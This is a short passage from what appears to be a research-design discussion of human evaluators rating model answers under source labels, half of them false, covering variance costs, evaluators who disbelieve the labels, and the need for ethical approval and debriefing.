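The labels make individual scores vary more, but this reduces precision only slightly. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, random shifts of 5 points up or down raise it to about 20.6, and the team needs about 6% more scores to compensate.

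The main weakness is that evaluators may not believe the labels. If 30% of them ignore the labels and guess the training group themselves, and are right 60% of the time, the false gap is 0.6 points. On openly partisan answers, perhaps 80% would ignore the labels and 95% of those would guess right, which would raise the false gap to 7.2 points. The team should ask evaluators at the end which labels they doubted, and report the most partisan answers separately.

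Half the labels are false, so the team would need ethical approval to use them and would have to explain the deception afterwards. Warning evaluators that some labels are wrong would be more honest, but it would encourage them to ignore the labels and go back to guessing which group trained the model.
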